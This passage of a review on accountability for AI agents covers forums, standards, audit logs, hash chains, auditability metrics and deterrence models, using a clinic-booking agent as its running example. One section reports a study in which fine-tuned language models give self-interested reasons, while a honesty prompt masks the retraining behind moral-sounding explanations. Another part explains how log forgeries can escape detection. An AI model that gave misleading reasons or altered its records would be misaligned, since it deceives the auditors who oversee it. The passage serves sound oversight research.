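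People who use these different meanings can both be right about the same institution. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites Grant and Keohane's finding that the World Bank was highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and highly unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The clinic's provider could easily be in the same position. It might send the clinic detailed monthly reports, answer every question and lose the contract if it performed badly, while the patients could not ask it anything.

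Whether the patient can be a forum herself depends on what she can do. Bovens doubts that all arrangements under which public agencies answer to their clients and to citizens' groups qualify as accountability, because the clients often cannot pass judgment or impose sanctions. A complaints form that only produces an automatic acknowledgment would fail his test. A procedure would probably pass if it obliged the clinic's director to meet the patient, answer her questions and accept an outside decision on compensation.

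The clinic may also face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The regulator may ask whether the clinic met its duties, a medical tribunal whether a doctor met professional standards, and a newspaper whether the public should be outraged. Each forum applies its own criteria, so the same account might satisfy one and fail another. In Chopra and Singh's notation, by contrast, each requirement names one account-taker and states what that party may expect. This makes the criteria clearer but gives little guidance on how to answer a journalist who applies different ones.

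When many people have contributed to a failure, a forum also has to decide whom to question. Bovens lists four strategies. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, question the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He considers individual judgment the fairest way to assign blame and punishment, but it requires the forum to find out who did what. Holding the organisation to account avoids most of that work. A regulator could ask the clinic to explain the missed appointment without first knowing who or what caused it.

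### Where a forum gets its standards

A forum needs something to judge conduct against. Lindberg says there can be no accountability without standards or measurable expectations, since nobody could tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable. His example is the informal network in which a powerful patron looks after clients. The clients may regularly extract favours, but the relationship does not count as accountability because nobody has specified what the patron owes them and only the patron knows what each one gets.

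Lechterman concludes that accountability for AI mainly serves to verify compliance with principles people have already settled, and that a theory of accountability cannot say what those principles should be. He identifies two conditions for accountability. The parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by what standards, and the account-giver must be able to supply one. Improving the clinic's records could help meet the second condition, but it would not settle whether loss of vision should count as an urgent symptom.

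Bovens seems to give accountability a larger role when he writes that people reproduce, internalise and sometimes adjust norms through it. The two views are compatible if the adjustment draws on more than the account. Suppose the regulator hears that the clinic followed its list and a patient lost her sight. The regulator learns from this account that following the list can end badly, but to change the list, somebody still has to weigh the harm of missing such cases against the harm of delaying other patients. That requires medical knowledge and a view about fairness.

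Lechterman argues that even before everyone agrees, formal mechanisms can expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing, and giving accounts can be an early step towards fuller regulation. This seems right for the clinic. People who disagree about whether the limit should be 24 hours or 36 can agree that an agent should not discard urgent messages unread, and a regulator that had collected explanations from a hundred clinics would be better placed to set a limit.

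### Who answers when software acts

When this relation is applied to AI, the actor may be the organisation that builds or uses the system, or the system itself. Kun uses both readings. He treats the AI as the actor when he complains that people cannot question today's AI, hold a discussion with it or sanction it. But in his description of a working mechanism, a forum questions a responsible party about the AI. Managers might review developers' work, voters might judge politicians on their AI policies, stakeholder groups might commission audits and publish the results, and regulators might audit companies. He cites Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, among others, for these examples and for the underlying relation, in which a forum requests information, discusses it and can impose a sanction.

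Kun describes the process as a sequence of states. Somebody delegates a task to an AI system, a forum asks for an explanation and receives a response, and the two sides debate it. The forum then judges and may impose a sanction, after which somebody updates the system. Kun includes the update because he thinks the purpose of the process is to improve future conduct. He also observes that writers on AI concentrate on the request and the response and often leave out the debate. Ojewale and colleagues reviewed 435 auditing tools and divided audits into seven stages, and Kun found no explicit stage for debate among them.

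The literature also contains little about consequences. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications of large language models, the text-generating systems behind most current AI agents. The studies most often treated human oversight and the disclosure of reasons in substance, and least often enforcement and redress. The review rated only 28 of the studies as high in quality, and most of the rest relied on simulations or conceptual argument. These counts do not show how often regulators act, but they suggest that the literature offers few tested ways of imposing consequences.

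Chaturvedi and colleagues also describe a difficulty specific to systems that can converse. The affected person deals with the software first and the people behind it only later, so the system appears responsive even though it has become less clear who must answer. Suppose the clinic's patient writes back to ask why she received no offer, and the agent replies within seconds with a courteous explanation and an apology. This exchange does not give her a forum if nobody at the clinic reads it and she has no way to take it further.

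### Whether the agent can be the account-giver

For Chopra and Singh, the clinic must answer for the agent's reply as well as the missed appointment. Lechterman reports that the philosophers Floridi and Sanders take a different view. They hold that AI systems, like nonhuman animals, lack the intentional states needed to be responsible for wrongdoing, but can still be accountable because people can sanction them by modifying or deleting them.

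Modifying a faulty agent is often sensible, but it is a poor substitute for sanctioning an account-giver. If the regulator orders the clinic to withdraw the agent, the clinic has to find another way to book appointments and the provider loses a customer. Both have a reason to do better next time, and the regulator could have directed the order at either of them without anyone calling the agent accountable. Treating modification as a sanction fits Lindberg's fifth condition especially badly. He wants the recipient to be able to penalise a refusal to explain, and deleting an agent that gave no explanation may remove one of the few possible sources of one.

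Given his remark about puppets, Lindberg would presumably not count a simple program that offers the next free slot as an account-giver, because it has no discretion. An agent built on a language model interprets messages and chooses what to offer, so it comes closer to having discretion. But discretion is only one of the conditions. A new employee at the clinic has discretion and, unlike the agent, a salary to lose, a reputation to protect and perhaps a professional body to face. The agent might produce a good explanation, but the clinic would still have the obligation to explain.

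Cranefield and Oren set blame aside and ask how software could take part in accountability. They consider open systems, in which agents built by different organisations have to work together without a protocol agreed in advance. An agent in such a system would have to anticipate questions before it started a task, perhaps by choosing a plan that included keeping a log. It would have to decide which information to keep as it worked. Afterwards, other agents or people would have to decide whether to ask for an account.

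Their example is an invented earthquake, in which robots and drones from several countries work under a human operator. A delivery robot takes a detour to let a rescue robot through, meets an obstacle that is not on its map and arrives hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. When the operator asks for an account, the delivery robot explains the detour, and the rescue robot confirms that it was on an urgent mission. The operator then asks the delivery robot why it did not request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow a request only if its mission has a priority above five and its map is at least a day old. The mission met the priority requirement, but the map was only two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour.

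The robot had broken no rule, so checking its conduct against its rules would have found nothing to correct. The operator found the fault by asking a series of questions, each prompted by the previous answer. This helps to explain why Cranefield and Oren think that norms and commitments, although important, do not fully capture accountability. Baldoni and colleagues had already built software in which an account is a sequence of events and the agents share a view of the task. Cranefield and Oren accept that this works for giving information, but they also want an open-ended debate, because agents from different organisations may differ in their knowledge, plans and norms.

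This objection to Chopra and Singh only partly succeeds. Their 2021 definition already includes standing to demand an explanation, and they describe organisations that revise their norms when the results are bad. But their notation does not describe the conversation, such as when to ask, how to test an answer and when to stop. Commitments could still specify who must take part in it. For example, the clinic might commit to answering follow-up questions within a week, but no drafter could write down all the questions in advance.

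The rest of the story supports Lechterman's point about standards. Worried about the obstacle, the operator orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpones their maintenance. A few days later several of them stop working, and the operator's own supervisor demands an account. The supervisor learns that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician and introduces a rule requiring it. The robot's honest account had revealed a problem, but the operator had to choose the remedy and chose a harmful one.

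The robots in the example give accounts, but the people above them decide what happens next. Letting software do the explaining is consistent with Chopra and Singh's view that organisations should answer for it. The wounded eventually receive their supplies because the operator sends a larger drone, but they never get to question anyone, and the scenario does not specify which organisation owes them an answer. Cranefield and Oren present this fictional scenario to motivate research, so it shows what agents would need to be able to do, but not whether present systems could do it reliably.

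### Whether to believe a model's account

A forum that questions an AI agent has to know how far it can trust the answers. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily the people who configure a language model can change the reasons it gives. The paper calls the model a "proxy actor", meaning that an auditor can examine its stated reasons as if they were an actor's account, without treating the model as a legal person or blaming it.

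The researchers used three fairly small models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They fine-tuned each one, meaning they trained it further on a narrower set of examples. One version of each model learned from everyday rules about fairness and cheating collected from online communities. Another learned from inverted versions of those rules, which a different AI model had written to favour self-interest. The researchers tested every version with no special instructions, with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) that encouraged honesty and fairness, and with one that encouraged breaking norms.

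In one experiment, each model faced 100 dilemmas. In some, a personal assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner, and in others, an administrator learns that favouritism decided an appointment. The model had to choose whether to reveal or conceal the information, and give a reason. Two of the researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them.

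| LLaMA version and system prompt | Main kinds of reason given |
|---|---|
| Original, no special prompt | Safety rules 40%, moral principles 40% |
| Trained on inverted rules, no special prompt | Self-interest 85% |
| Original, prompt to break norms | Self-interest 85% |
| Trained on inverted rules, prompt for honesty and fairness | Moral principles 100% |

The last row should worry a regulator most. The training had changed the model, but with a suitable prompt every sampled reason appealed to moral principle. Someone reading only those reasons could not have told that the model had learned from the inverted rules. An organisation could produce the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone, by adding a line about honesty to its standing instructions.

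The percentages rest on small samples. The researchers classified 180 LLaMA responses across nine combinations of training and prompt, or 20 for each, so 85 per cent is 17 responses. Fine-tuning can change a model's account a great deal, but the size of the change depends on the model. After the same training on inverted rules, with no special prompt, about 65 per cent of Pixtral's reasons were self-interested, though many of its outputs were incoherent, while about 70 per cent of Qwen's reasons remained moral.

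A larger test used 1,819 examples for each version, with two other AI models as judges. The original LLaMA both followed the reference norm and acted consistently with its stated rule in 90.3 per cent of responses. After training on the inverted rules, that share fell to 18.9 per cent. In 63.4 per cent of responses, the retrained model departed from the norm but still acted consistently with its stated rule. The figures for consistency are less reliable, because the judges agreed well on whether a response followed the norm but only weakly on whether the action matched the stated rule.

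Nguyen and colleagues think that consistent accounts of bad conduct are more dangerous than confused ones, because a forum can tell that something is wrong from a vague or contradictory excuse but has more trouble contesting a clear and coherent one. This is plausible, but the experiment included no forum to question the models or decide whether to believe them. The retrained version of LLaMA was also hardly more explicit about its stance than the original, so the clearest contrast was with the version trained on the ordinary rules.

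Nguyen and colleagues are also inconsistent about which choice was safe. They treat keeping the secret as the safety goal when setting up the dilemmas, but treat concealment as the sign of a misaligned model when discussing the results. This makes it hard to say how often the models acted badly, but it matters less for the finding that training and prompts changed the reasons the models gave.

A more basic problem is that a model's stated reasons may not describe the process that produced its choice. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the research on this and reply that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers because it cannot observe the actor's reasoning. Forums do have to work with what they are told, but Bovens lets them question whether the information is adequate as well as whether the conduct was legitimate. An explanation unrelated to the real cause is inadequate, however reasonable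 it sounds. It could also lead to the wrong repair, as when a clinic hires another doctor because its agent blamed a full calendar when it had misread the message.

Stated reasons can still help an auditor notice that something has changed. In the experiment, the phrase "protect reputation" appeared in nearly 10 per cent of the retrained LLaMA's outputs in the norm-breaking conditions. The frequency of selected keywords in each model's outputs also closely tracked their frequency in its training data. However, the terms that best distinguished the two sets of training data ranked in roughly the opposite order in the outputs, so the link between outputs and training data was not entirely clear. An auditor would also need the training data, which a provider may refuse to share.

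The regulator can ask the clinic's agent why it offered the patient nothing, and the answer may suggest where to look. If the agent says that no appointment was free, the regulator can check that day's calendar and ask the clinic what instructions the agent had when it replied. The clinic should not be able to meet its own duty to explain by forwarding the agent's message.

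## Accountability as traceability and logging

The regulator needs evidence from another source to test the agent's explanation. Four failures would have looked the same to the patient. The clinic's spam filter may have blocked her message before it reached the agent. The agent may have misread the message, which would suggest a fault in the provider's software. The calendar may have been full, which would suggest that the clinic employs too few doctors. Or the agent may have found a free slot and held it back because a manager had told it to keep afternoons for regular patients.

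Without records, nobody can tell which of these happened. The regulator can still demand an explanation, but the clinic can only guess, and nobody can prove the guess wrong. The regulator can also still impose a fine, but if it fines the clinic for a fault in the provider's software, the provider has little reason to repair it. This is the strongest argument for building accountability on records. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) applies it to AI in general, arguing that without traceable logs nobody can hold developers to account for what they claim about their systems. It cites as a precedent the flight data recorder, which spares crash investigators from relying on what the airline or the manufacturer remembers.

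### Tracing as the definition or as the means

Some computer scientists define accountability as traceability. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, say that a protocol provides accountability if it can identify every party whose departure from the protocol causes a security violation. The definition is precise enough for software to check whether a protocol meets it, and they applied it to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise combines accountability and traceability in one design principle, which requires each security-relevant action to be traceable to the party on whose behalf it is taken. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes this principle but observes that nothing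 in a traced record determines whether the action was justified.

Weitzner and colleagues left that judgment to the law, in work that *Designing Accountable Systems* calls a landmark. Earlier systems tried to protect privacy by keeping unauthorised people away from the data. Weitzner and colleagues proposed systems in which investigators could easily trace a leak, so that the courts could punish whoever was responsible.

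Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, also treats records as a means to accountability, which he defines as answerability. Records give the account-taker evidence for assigning responsibility, but he warns that they "do little" if people ignore them or fail to act on them. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) similarly distinguishes answerability, which concerns who is accountable, from auditability, which concerns how others can hold them to account.

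According to Kroll, a record must have fidelity, meaning that it accurately describes what the system did, and integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it between the event and the review. Both must be evident to the overseer and to anyone who relies on the overseer's judgment. The clinic's patient, for example, may never read the log, but she needs some reason to trust the regulator's reading of it.

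Kroll does not want organisations to record everything, just as nobody asks for a neurological account of a civil servant's decision. He would first work out what oversight a system needs and then choose the records to support it. This is sensible advice but hard to follow completely, because Kroll values oversight partly for cases where people cannot write the right rule in advance, as often happens with questions such as whether someone's consent was "informed". An overseer may therefore ask something that nobody anticipated when designing the log. Cranefield and Oren add that the two parties may disagree about which information is relevant, and that what is relevant can change over time.

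### Why a list of events is not enough

Kroll illustrates the need for wider records with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself soon after launch in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight, a software routine crashed while converting a number into a format too small to hold it. The backup and active copies of the software were running the same computation, so both failed. The guidance software then received bad data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the resulting forces tore the boosters off. Direct losses were about $370 million.

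A complete log of these events would show how the rocket was lost, but not why the routine was running in flight when the rocket needed it only on the ground. The engineers had left it on in case of a short launch delay, and the inquiry board found that they had not fully understood what this might lead to. The log would also not show why the conversion had no protection. Developers had decided to leave it unprotected for efficiency on the previous rocket, Ariane 4, and the Ariane 5 team reused the code.

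Kroll's later paper *Outlining Traceability* (2021) turns this lesson into a principle of traceability, which requires evidence of how a system worked and how and why people created it, in enough detail to explain its behavior. Kroll derived specific requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the tools available to practitioners, and found gaps between the two.

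*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes one such gap in software development. Makers of physical systems often keep a design history file of safety-relevant decisions. Software developers have tools that automatically save every version of the code, but they record changes in requirements or goals in ad hoc documents, if at all. An auditor can therefore find out which line of code changed and when, but may not be able to find out why.

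At the clinic, the design records would show who drew up the list of urgent symptoms, how the provider tested the agent, and who approved any instruction to keep afternoons free. If the log showed that the agent found a free slot at 14:00 and did not offer it, the regulator would need the design records to tell whether the agent had malfunctioned or had done what a manager wanted.

### What an agent's action log holds

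The agent's log should let an auditor follow the run from the patient's message to the reply. At 09:02 the agent receives her message reporting chest pain. The log entry should include the full text, the time, the agent's instructions at that point and any notes it read from earlier conversations. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source AI assistant, counts this use of memory among the things an investigator has to reconstruct.

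At 09:03 the agent searches the calendar. This is a tool call, a request from the agent to another program. The log entry should name the tool and give the parameters, such as the dates and doctors the agent asked about, and the output, here one free slot at 14:00 that day. If the log shows only that a search took place, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent searched the wrong week.

At 09:04 the agent offers the patient an appointment on Thursday, three days later. The log entry should include the reply and confirmation that the email system delivered it. If a receptionist had to approve the reply, the log should also record who approved it, when they did so, and what they saw on the screen.

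Each entry also needs to identify who acted. If the agent uses the receptionist's login, an auditor cannot distinguish its actions from hers, so the agent should have its own identifier, linked to the person or organisation it is acting for. Cranefield and Oren would also record the options the agent considered and its justification for its choice, although a model's stated reasons may not describe what produced that choice.

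### How a hash chain exposes a change

Someone at the clinic might want to edit the 09:03 entry, because it shows that a doctor was free. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a strong function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on every entry up to that point.

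A toy version can be worked by hand. Suppose the computer encodes the clinic's three entries as the numbers 412, 655 and 230. To get each fingerprint, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the code of the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. It starts from zero, so entry 1 has the fingerprint 412. For entry 2, 31 × 412 + 655 = 13,427, which leaves a remainder of 466. For entry 3, 31 × 466 + 230 = 14,676, which leaves 718.

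Now somebody changes entry 2 to "no free slots before Thursday", which the computer encodes as 309. The correct fingerprint for entry 2 becomes 120, because 31 × 412 + 309 = 13,081. The fingerprint for entry 3 also changes, to 959, although its text is the same.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, message received, chest pain | 412 | 412 |
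| 2 | 09:03, calendar searched, 14:00 today is free | 466 | 120 |
| 3 | 09:04, Thursday offered | 718 | 959 |

If the forger changes only the text, the auditor recomputes the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets 120, but finds 466 in the file. If the forger replaces 466 with 120, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the file still has 718. If the forger replaces that too, all three entries agree again, and nobody could detect the forgery from the file alone. The auditor can catch it only by comparing the last fingerprint with a copy of the original 718 that the forger could not reach.

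The clinic could provide such a copy by sending its latest fingerprint to the regulator every hour. The toy rule would still be useless in practice, because it has only 997 possible fingerprints, so a forger could soon find a text that served their purpose and produced the right fingerprint.

### What an intact chain can hide

If the clinic sends its fingerprint to the regulator every hour, anyone who controls the log can rewrite the 09:03 entry at 09:30 and recompute everything after it before the 10:00 fingerprint is sent. They could also delete the last entry, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. Digital signatures help, because a forger would need the private signing key, but the clinic's own administrators may hold that key.

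A chain also doesn't reveal actions that were never logged. If the agent can reach the calendar through a second program that keeps no log, its searches there leave no gap in the numbering and no broken fingerprint. Kroll gives the example of a computerised lottery whose operator could easily run the correctly written program millions of times, then announce the draw with the winner they prefer. A log of that one draw would be accurate and intact even though the operator had rigged the lottery.

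The hash chain also does not prevent false entries. If the calendar program wrongly reports that 14:00 is free, or the agent's software writes "reply sent" before the email system rejects the message, the log will preserve the error. In Kroll's terms, a hash chain protects the integrity of a record from the moment someone publishes its fingerprint, but the record's fidelity depends on how the software wrote it. An auditor could check some entries against other sources, such as the patient's inbox.

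### *Auditable Agents* and its five dimensions

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out what a log would need for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict about an AI agent. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct what happened, check it against policy and assign responsibility.

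The paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is almost true by definition, because the paper describes auditability as whatever evidence accountability requires. The more informative part of the paper divides that evidence into five dimensions, each of which supplies one part of the auditor's verdict.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the clinic's log could fall short |
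|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It records a calendar search but not the dates |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier reply that a safety check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the conduct comply? | It omits the time of the appointment on offer |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the booking tool but not the agent that called it |
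| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues propose measures for each. Action recoverability has two, because a log can omit whole actions or omit details of the actions it includes. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the log preserves for those actions. Suppose the clinic's agent takes ten relevant actions and the log contains eight. Four of the eight have all five necessary details and the other four have two. Coverage is 8/10, or 0.8, and fidelity is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.4)/8, or 0.7.

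Policy checkability has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record is not enough to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a detail missing from every relevant entry, the result is always undecidable. To check the clinic's promise, an auditor needs to know when the patient wrote, whether her symptoms were on the list and when the appointment starts. If the log never includes appointment times, the auditor can't decide any case from it, however many entries it has. In practice the auditor could look up the time in the calendar, but Nian and colleagues require the log alone to be enough.

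The scheme covers only policies that software can check, such as a rule that an agent must get a user's approval before it uses a certain tool. It excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Kroll, by contrast, values review after the event because people often cannot state the standard precisely enough for software to check.

To attribute responsibility, investigators need a log that preserves the chain of delegation from the tool that acted, through the agent that called it, to the person or organisation that set the task. Finding the cause of a failure is a separate task. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) says that most monitoring tools already let an investigator put an agent's steps in order, but that this isn't enough to identify which component caused an outcome. To do that, the investigator has to rerun a step with one action changed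 and everything else the same, including the random choices made in generating the text.

At the clinic, an investigator might replay the run without the instruction to keep afternoons free. If the agent then offered 14:00 and its random choices were the same as before, the instruction made the difference. Otherwise, the new offer might be luck. Repeating the random choices requires the log to preserve information that few people would think to keep for an ordinary review.

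Nian and colleagues classify records by integrity into those that anyone can alter undetected, those that only allow additions, those that are hash-chained and those that are signed. Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. A clinic that starts signing its log after a complaint can protect it from then on, but cannot prove that nobody changed it before then.

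### Before, during and after the run

Nian and colleagues argue that evidence from any single stage of an agent's life is not enough, so they combine three mechanisms, which they call detect, enforce and recover. Detection means inspecting the code and settings before deployment. An inspector might notice that the clinic's email tool writes no log, which is a likely gap, but could not know what the agent would do once patients began writing to it.

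Enforcement happens during the run, when a program intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, checks it against policy, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for human approval. The program also records each decision. Interception is the only point at which a system can both observe an action and create protected evidence of it. Nian and colleagues answer people who think blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them by pointing out that the same program can do both.

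Recovery happens afterwards, when an investigator reconstructs events from whatever evidence survives. Agents' outputs often end up in reports, emails or other companies' systems without the original log, and each firm may hold only some of the records. The investigator can sometimes infer who did what, but cannot recover a detail that nobody recorded and that left no other trace.

### What the evidence supports

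Nian and colleagues support each mechanism with a separate piece of evidence. For detection, they scanned six prominent open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a tool that looks for security weaknesses in code. It reported 617 weaknesses and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model, which could let an attacker misuse them.

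These are security findings, and the scan did not measure whether an auditor could reconstruct what any of the six systems had done. Nian and colleagues argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. Their argument is reasonable for evidence integrity, since an intruder could tamper with the log, but less convincing for the other dimensions, because a tool can accept dangerous input and still record every call in full.

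There is also reason to be cautious about the number 617, since only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers later scanned OpenClaw with a newer version of the tool, automated sorting marked 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. At least two of the six projects are research software (a simulation of human behaviour and a benchmark), so they may not represent what a clinic would buy.

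The evidence for enforcement is stronger. Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls, blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that the researchers had selected, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and less than 23.1 milliseconds in 99 per cent of them. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so a patient would not notice the delay. Aegis also produced signed, hash-chained records.

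This makes it hard to argue that tamper-evident logging would slow an agent down too much. But the result covers only delay, not the cost of storing the records and protecting the private information in them. Aegis recorded which component made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. In the clinic's case, it might show that the booking agent searched the calendar but not who had told the agent to keep afternoons free.

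To recover authorship after someone has removed the names and logs, the researchers tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the words each agent generates. An auditor with the right key can use the signal to work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens, the small units of text that models produce. In a test of full identity removal, agent-level attribution was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, but the comparison methods reached at most 4.2 per cent.

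Some information about responsibility can therefore survive the loss of a log if someone built the signal into the agents beforehand. The method recovers the authorship and order of the passages, but the clinic's regulator could not use it to find out whether 14:00 was free. Nian and colleagues say that it cannot check policies or repair altered records.

All three tools come from the same research group, which acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen the case. The researchers have not carried out a complete audit, which would measure all five dimensions on one working system and reach a verdict. They also have no evidence on how high the scores need to be, so a clinic with coverage of 0.8 would not know whether that was good enough. For now, they propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" answering six questions, one for each dimension and one about what happens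 when logs are missing.

### Whose record it is

Nian and colleagues focus on what an auditor needs. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that the person whose computer runs an agent should be entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what the agent does there. People already have rights to see data organisations hold about them, and Zhang would extend this idea to actions software takes on their behalf. The need for such a record is clearest when someone runs an agent at home and no company manages the log.

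Zhang built a system called PunkGo to put the idea into practice. Every action the agent takes must pass through a small trusted program, which checks permissions and writes the log. PunkGo uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple hash chain. The program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log. Proving that an entry belongs to the log requires only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root. For 10,000 entries the proof takes 448 bytes (14 hashes of 32 bytes each), whereas someone checking a simple chain might have to work through thousands of entries.

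Zhang reports a median delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds per action, and says that adversarial tests confirmed the system's guarantees, including that an agent could not alter entries or exceed its permissions. These guarantees do not extend to the owner, because a person with full administrative control of the computer can stop the trusted program, edit the stored log and build a new tree. That may be tolerable for someone who only wants to know what their own assistant has been doing, but if the clinic ran PunkGo on its own server, the regulator would still be relying on the clinic's honesty. Zhang leaves secure hardware and outside comparison of the roots to future work.

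An international exchange on AI safety that Singapore organised in May 2026 produced a broader principle, under which authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Zhang's log concentrates on actions, while the Singapore principle also covers records of reasoning, such as which plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. The principle makes developers responsible for building the logging system and an interface through which users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers are responsible for protecting the logs and monitoring them for problems. Where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them must keep the records consistent across organisations.

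This division of work would help the clinic and its provider agree on who keeps which records, a question Zhang mostly avoids by focusing on personal computers. The patient gains less from either proposal. The right Zhang proposes belongs to the machine's owner, and the agent that answered the patient was not running on her machine. Under the Singapore principle, she could read the log only if she counted as an authorised party, and the clinic might well prefer to exclude her.

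## Accountability as deterrence

If the clinic expected the regulator to read its log and penalise it for what the log showed, it could treat patients better even if it never showed them the log. Some security researchers base their definition of accountability on this deterrent effect. The computer scientist Butler Lampson gave the basic argument in 2009. He argued that a burglar can usually get past a locked front door, but is deterred by a chance of prison that is small yet large enough to make burglary not worth the risk.

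Deterrence gives computers on the internet less protection, because attackers are hard to find. Lampson proposed that a machine holding anything important should accept risky input only from sources its owner could punish. The punishment might be a fine, dismissal or expulsion from a community. Often it is enough to undo the action, which is the financial system's main tool for security. Records matter because they supply the chain of evidence. The owner can then leave access fairly open and deal with misbehaviour afterwards.

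*Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011) gives a medical example. A physician is with a patient of another practice who needs emergency help, but she has no routine access to that practice's records. Strict access controls would keep her from seeing the records when the patient most needs her to. The practice could instead let her in if she provides her medical ID and a short description of the emergency, log both, and periodically audit all such entries. She could lie about the emergency, but the legal and professional consequences of being caught would discourage her.

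### Accountable means punishable

Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011) turn this idea into a definition in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*. An entity is accountable with respect to a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is a non-zero probability that it "is, or could be, punished". The words "could be" cover cases such as police who discover minor crimes during a long investigation and ignore them to avoid alerting their main suspects. The minor offenders are still accountable, because the police could have acted.

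This definition doesn't require anyone to explain anything or to have standing to expect the conduct. But Feigenbaum and her co-authors distinguish being accountable from being accountable *to* someone, who must be able to actively impose the punishment. The clinic is accountable to the regulator if the regulator can fine it, and to the patient only if she can make it worse off, perhaps with a review that drives customers away.

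The punisher also does not need a right to punish. Feigenbaum and colleagues prefer to speak of the ability to impose sanctions, whereas Grant and Keohane define accountability partly as a right to impose them. Feigenbaum and colleagues accept that punishing without the right may itself break some rule, but they still count it as punishment.

### Traces, utilities and two kinds of punishment

The formal model describes activity in a system as a trace, a sequence of events in the order they happened, each attributed to the participant who performed it. A trace that cannot continue is an outcome. Each participant has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much that participant benefits. The value of an unfinished trace to a participant is the average utility of the outcomes that could follow, weighted by their probability. If the probabilities are unknown, the model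 can rank outcomes by how typical they are and consider only the most typical.

A violation is an event that breaks the policy, and no later event can undo it. The clinic's failure is harder to represent because it is something that did not happen, and the traces record the order of events but not their time. For policies that require a response within a certain number of events, Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest counting only events by the party that had to respond. If the clinic must make an offer within five actions of an urgent message and none of the five is an offer, the fifth action is the violation.

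A violation is automatically punished if the violator can expect to be worse off as soon as it commits it:

expected utility after the violation < expected utility without the violation

The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the other bidder's bid. The policy is that everyone should bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose a painting is worth 60 to a bidder, and she bids 90. If her rival bids 80, she wins and pays 20 more than the painting is worth to her. If she bids 40 and the rival bids 50, she misses a painting that she could have had for 50. If the rival bids 30, lying makes no difference, because she wins and pays 30 either way. Lying never helps her and sometimes hurts her, so on average it leaves her worse off.

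Mediated punishment requires the violation to cause a further event, such as a fine. It is hard to choose what to compare the violator's position with, because unrelated luck may have changed it. In an example from the 2011 papers, Bob shoplifts a rare book, crashes his car, sells the book for $5,000 and wins $10,000 in a lottery. The model compares his position with one in which the theft and its effects are absent but the crash and lottery win still happen. A fine of $4,000 is therefore not a punishment, because Bob is still $1,000 better off for having stolen the book. A fine of $6,000 is a punishment, even if he is richer than when he entered the shop.

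Punishment in this sense may still fail to deter. If Bob had a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying the $6,000 fine, he would be accountable under the definition, but his expected fine would be $60 against a gain of $5,000. Feigenbaum and colleagues leave open whether the definition should require a higher probability, such as one half. They treat effectiveness as a separate question. They imagine a population in which a three-year sentence deters most people from theft, ten years deters some of the others, a life sentence deters a few more, and nothing deters the rest. The model can use the most typical utility function, so three years counts as a punishment even for a thief whom no sentence would have deterred.

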